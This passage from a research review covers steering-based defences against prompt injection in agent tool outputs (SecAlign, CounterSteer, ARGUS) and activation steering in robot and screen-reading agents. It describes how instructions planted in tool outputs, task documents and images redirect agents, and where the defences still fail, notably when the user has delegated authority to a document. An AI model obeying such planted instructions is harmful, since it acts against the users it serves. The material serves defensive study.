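Fine-tuning did better here. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions, limited the same search to 1 success in 18, although its training included the same families of wording. When a tool call's arguments matter most, Russinovich recommends having software check where they came from before it runs the call. Shi and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, since no one can train a model against every attack.

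### Using the facts without following the instructions

Editing every tool-output token also affects harmless text. To measure this, Russinovich put standard test questions inside tool outputs and applied CounterSteer at its normal strength in gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on school arithmetic didn't change, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points. The share of formatting instructions the model followed on the IFEval test also fell, by 15.2 points. Part of this last drop is intended, because the instructions were inside a tool output and the edit is meant to stop the model from following such instructions.

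Webpage summaries also scored about 7 to 9 points lower with a judge than summaries written under other defences that alter the context, and a manual check confirmed that some facts were missing. Much of the general loss in performance may come from disturbing the activations at all. On AgentDojo, two random directions of the same size reduced ordinary performance more than CounterSteer's direction did. A better direction might therefore not recover much performance, while a weaker edit would give less protection.

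The problem is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a program's installation manual or an email listing tasks. ASIDE marks every outside document as data, even in these cases, and its tests didn't include such requests. CounterSteer's direction is weak or absent when the user has told the agent to follow a document, so the edit may not disrupt these tasks much, but it also doesn't block instructions that an attacker has added to the document.

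Nine of AgentDojo's user tasks delegate authority this way, and they account for 36 of the 180 test cases. With gpt-oss-20b, every attack that succeeded despite CounterSteer involved one of these tasks. None of the 141 attacks that Russinovich counted in the other cases succeeded, compared with 39.0% without the defence. The model cannot reliably distinguish the manual's real steps from ones an attacker added, because the user asked it to follow both. Checks outside the model, such as asking the user to confirm a payment, seem better suited to these cases.

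### Images returned by tools

None of these defences seems to have a published test on screenshots or other images that a tool returned to an agent. The closest work is *ARGUS* (2025), which steers models away from following instructions hidden in images, video and sound. It checks for an attack at an early layer, edits the activations a few layers later, and checks them again at a later layer. For images in Qwen2-VL-7B, these three steps happen at layers 6, 13 and 20 respectively.

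In InternVL3.5-8B, ARGUS lowered attack success on images from 8.6% to 0.0% and barely changed utility on clean images (65.5% to 65.3%). In Qwen2-Audio-7B, it lowered attack success from 6.4% to 0.0% and raised utility under attack from 28.2% to 43.1%. These attacks rarely worked even without a defence, and in InternVL a written warning in the system prompt alone lowered the rate to 1.0%, so it is hard to tell from these results how much steering adds.

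To extend CounterSteer to screenshots, developers could easily find the positions to edit, because the software records which ones hold a screenshot. But CounterSteer's directions come from text, and image activations often have much larger norms, so developers would have to refit the strength and perhaps the direction too. The edit would also have to cover the whole screenshot, unlike local edits that replace one object, because an instruction could be anywhere in it. The agent would still need to read the buttons and figures in the edited screenshot, and the losses on multiple-choice questions and webpage summaries suggest that this needs careful testing.

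## What happens when the visual input of an acting model is steered?

Steering has changed how high a robot arm lifts an object, which object it picks up, and whether a screen-reading agent clicks or stops. Little of this shows that the model perceived the scene differently, because most of the edits were made at action positions, at the position just before the output, or at every position at once. No published test seems to have steered only the image tokens of an acting model.

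### From image to movement and back

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images, a written instruction and often readings from the robot's joints, and produces movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a language model generates action tokens one at a time, and software decodes them into commands. In π0.5, a separate transformer called the action expert attends to the language model's layers and produces a short sequence of continuous movements. The action expert has 50 positions of its own.

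Each movement changes the next image. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the same loop for agents that operate a computer, with a screenshot in place of the camera image:

action(t) = policy(instruction, image(t))

state(t+1) = result of action(t) in state(t)

image(t+1) = view of state(t+1)

Suppose an arm closes half the remaining gap to a cup at every step. An edit that pushes each movement 1 cm to the left leaves the arm about 2 cm off, because the camera keeps showing the error and the arm keeps correcting half of it. An edit that makes the cup appear 5 cm further left leaves the arm 5 cm off, however well it corrects, because it is moving toward the wrong place. Feedback can therefore limit the error from steering the arm's movements, but not the error from steering where the cup appears to be. Real policies can do worse than this example, since a small error can lead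 to a view unlike anything in training, and the next movement may then be worse.

Editing an object's image tokens is also harder when the camera moves. *ActPrune* (2026) notes that VLA models process hundreds of image tokens at every control step, and that the view from a wrist camera changes across the whole frame. Software would have to find a cup again at each step to keep steering the patches over it. The patches that matter also differ between stages of a task. *APS-VLA* (2026) trained a small network to choose which image tokens a robot policy keeps. The robot missed details of contact and failed to grasp when the network's training signal came only from future images. With a signal from actions alone, it grasped the object but released it outside the bowl. Steering the patches over the bowl might therefore have no effect until the robot is about to release the object.

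### Models that follow directions

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies four models that guide a robot using written directions, such as "go up the stairs". Each model receives these directions, the current image and a sample of earlier images.

The researchers first blurred parts of the current image and measured how far the predicted path moved. Of the 1% of pixels with the most influence, 48–66% lay in regions people had marked as important for the next move, so the models also responded strongly to regions people had not marked. Deleting words from the instruction left the predicted path unchanged in 48% of cases for AwareVLN, but in only 3% for NaVILA.

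They then had the models attempt whole routes in simulation while blurring a share of the earlier images, starting with the oldest. The table gives the percentage of routes completed.

| Model | No blurring | 50% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

All four models still performed fairly well with half their visual memory removed. When 90% was removed, AwareVLN's performance fell the most, even though blurring had changed its individual decisions comparatively little. An edit's effect on one decision can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on a whole route.

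Makowski and colleagues steered two of the models. In DualVLN, they found neurons in the feed-forward layers whose output favours words such as "forward" or "left". They fixed the activations of neurons for the intended direction at 10 and those for the opposing direction at −10, but don't specify token positions. Steering towards "forward" and away from turning increased forward moves by 3.2% and cut left turns by 19.3%, but cut right turns by only 0.8%. Steering towards "left" and away from "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and cut right turns by 3.0%. Most of the changes were in the intended direction, but they come from five episodes and don't show whether the robot reached its goal more often.

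In AwareVLN, adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer increased how often the model reasoned in words before moving. Without steering, it reasoned in 12% of decisions with its usual camera and 3% with a lower fisheye camera. The vector was meant to make the first output token begin a piece of reasoning, so it was presumably added at the final prompt position, which determines that token. With the fisheye camera, the rate rose to 20% at a strength of 0.5, 55% at 1, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4. Random vectors never raised it above 3%.

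The same vector, computed in simulation, seemed to help a real robot. Without steering, the robot succeeded in 37.2% of trials. When an operator judged that it had failed, they turned on steering at a strength of 3 and let it continue, which raised total success to 74.4%. These percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries from 27 failures. However, the experiment never gave the robot a second chance without steering, so some of the recoveries might have happened anyway. The edit also didn't change the image tokens, so any better understanding of the scene would have come from the added reasoning.

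### Robot arms

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced the neuron method that Makowski and colleagues later used. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation:

output = Σ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ

Each neuron's vector wᵢ makes some words more likely. Häon and colleagues chose neurons whose words related to a concept such as speed, and replaced their activations fᵢ(x) with a constant. They specify which layers and neurons they edited but not which token positions, so the edit presumably applied to image, instruction and action positions alike.

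In simulation, steering "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move an average of 27.73% further per step than steering "slow" neurons did. Steering "up" neurons throughout the network produced an average movement of 0.098 along the measured axis, compared with 0.086 for the later half of the layers alone and 0.007 for the earlier half alone.

On a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, steering "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, but steering "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the researchers computed the steered movements at each step but carried out only the unsteered ones. Every version therefore received the same images, which made the movements directly comparable but meant that steering couldn't affect what the model saw next. In the height test, the arm carried out the steered movements.

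Buurmeijer and colleagues tested steering in the full loop with π0.5. They average the language model's activations over all its tokens and train a linear formula to predict a feature of the robot's behaviour, such as how it will grasp an object. If W is the formula's weights and the prediction falls short of the wanted range by g, they add

u = g·W / ‖W‖²

to every token, including the image and instruction tokens. This moves the prediction exactly to the edge of the range. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted, as a percentage of rollouts.

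| Wanted behaviour | Test | No steering | Written instruction | Häon's neurons | Vector at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | Simulation | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | Real arm | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | Real arm | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | Real arm | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

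These gains are large, and the researchers ran 50 rollouts per method for each task on the real arm. In the blender and oven tasks, though, they checked only whether the robot picked up the right object, not whether it finished the task.

They also prove that adding the same vector to every token is the smallest edit, in total squared size, that shifts the average by a given amount. Shifting the average of 500 tokens by editing just one would take a vector 500 times as long, with a total squared size 500 times as large. This doesn't show that steering every token is best, because the robot's movement doesn't depend only on the average. Differences between positions can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) replaced the activations at π0.5's action positions with a reconstruction from their average, and success fell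 from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Their main experiment gives the best evidence of what action positions control. They recorded π0.5's activations while it performed one task, then copied them into the action expert while the model performed another. The edit covered all 50 action positions at two layers, at every step, and left the image and instruction tokens unchanged. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time and completed its current task in 2.6% of episodes. Random edits of the same size did not redirect it.

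On a real UR10e arm, activations from a block-stacking task made the robot reach for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, even though it was told to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording, the steered arm went to the old location in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air or whatever else was there. The unsteered arm went to the object. These runs also reused the recorded run's sampling noise, which may have helped reproduce the path, but the simulations did not reuse noise.

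By contrast, editing the instruction positions restored the robot's choice of goal in four of five VLA models when it received no instruction, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. But the instruction may matter little when the scene already makes the task obvious. Without any instruction, π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time on tasks that the visible objects largely determined, but only 5.8% of the time where the same scene allowed several goals. When π0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. Steering the instruction positions may therefore work best in ambiguous scenes.

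SmolVLA, a smaller model, separates goals from movements less cleanly. Copying activations into its action expert redirected the robot in 78.6% of cases, but copying them into its language model also did so in 25.6%. Copying a whole set of activations is a much larger intervention than adding one vector.

A steering vector for a robot may represent a memorised path. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most of the features they extracted from π0.5 and OpenVLA corresponded to sequences from particular training demonstrations. A minority, including features for grasping, applied across tasks and scenes, and steering them in simulation had the expected effects. Training on small robot datasets made memorisation worse. *SteerAct* (2026) adjusts this kind of steering as the task proceeds, using the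 recent activity of one feature chosen because it distinguishes successful from failed attempts.

Another option is to intervene on the action tokens and leave the activations unchanged. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan, 2026) feeds a user's input into the action tokens as the model generates them. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5% for closing a drawer after placing an object in it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% for swapping objects. Some of this gain comes from the user, who supplies information that the policy lacks.

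### Agents that read screenshots

A screen-reading agent can recognise the right button and still click the wrong place. *Seg2Click* (2026) distinguishes agents that generate a click's coordinates as text from those that score each image patch and click on a high-scoring one. The first kind must translate what it has recognised into exact numbers, which *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) identifies as a major source of errors. In an agent that scores patches, editing an image token could change the click directly, even if the model would still describe the button correctly.

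In the main steering study on such agents, *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) deliberately did not steer the screenshot. They gave agents impossible instructions, such as clicking a red button when every button was blue. The agents usually clicked something anyway, sometimes after mentioning the conflict in their reasoning.

Their method, ConflictGuard, adds a written request to check the instruction against the screen. It also compares the current activation with directions that indicate a conflict, and steers only if the similarity passes a threshold. It steers the final prompt position during prefill and the generated tokens during decoding. To build the steering vector, the researchers took ordinary, feasible tasks and gave each two prepared responses, one that stopped and one that clicked. Both responses used the same screenshot, so the vector represents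 a difference between actions rather than between things on the screen.

Averaged over five agents, the share of impossible instructions that the agent correctly declined rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, compared with about 28% with the written request alone. Success on feasible tasks fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The threshold was needed because steering on every input cut success on feasible tasks from 70.8% to 46.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% in UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

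Those tests scored one action per screenshot, so a wrong click had no consequences. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 longer tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B, and half of these turned out to be impossible only after several steps. The agent correctly stopped in 2% of the impossible tasks without steering, 12% with the written request and 36% with ConflictGuard. The improvement is clear but much smaller than in the single-step tests, where the same model went from 11.4% to 70.1%.

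### Telling a changed action from a changed perception

Buurmeijer and colleagues' steered robot always chose the banana over the fork. The fork might no longer have looked like a fork to the model, the model might have recognised both objects and preferred the banana, or the arm might have drifted towards the banana's side of the table. The edit covered every token, so its position can't settle the matter. Three further tests could:

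| Test, with the same edit | Perception changed | Choice of object changed | Movement changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how many metal objects are on the table | Wrong count | Right count | Right count |
| Swap the fork and the banana | Arm goes to the banana | Arm goes to the banana | Arm goes to the banana's old place |
| Ask the robot to move a cup without touching the fork | Arm may hit the fork | Task succeeds | Arm drifts the same way as before |

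Grant and colleagues tested a version of the swap by displacing an object, and their result clearly points to a changed movement. The design of π0.5 supports this interpretation because the action expert reads from the language model, but the image tokens don't read from the expert. An edit in the expert therefore can't alter how the model represents the current image, although it does change the next image by moving the arm. ConflictGuard's edits also come after the screenshot, so they can't change its image tokens.

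Asking the model what it sees is most informative if the edit covers only the image tokens and the model describes the whole scene, as in the tests that replaced a cat with a dog in still images. Many robot policies can't answer at all, because after training they produce only actions. In those cases, a classifier trained on unsteered activations could check whether the model still represents a fork, but it wouldn't show that the policy uses this information. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour often barely depended on it.

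Researchers can separate an edit's immediate effect from its later consequences by running the policy in two ways. In the first, every version of the policy receives the same recorded images, as in Häon and colleagues' speed test, so any difference comes directly from the edit. In the second, the steered robot moves and receives the images that result. If the edit's effect differs between the two, the new images are adding to it or correcting it.

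Steering image tokens is probably easiest to test in screen-reading agents. A general model such as Qwen3-VL can both describe a screenshot and click on it, so researchers could edit the tokens covering one button, ask the model to read the button's label, and then give it one task that needs the button and another that doesn't.
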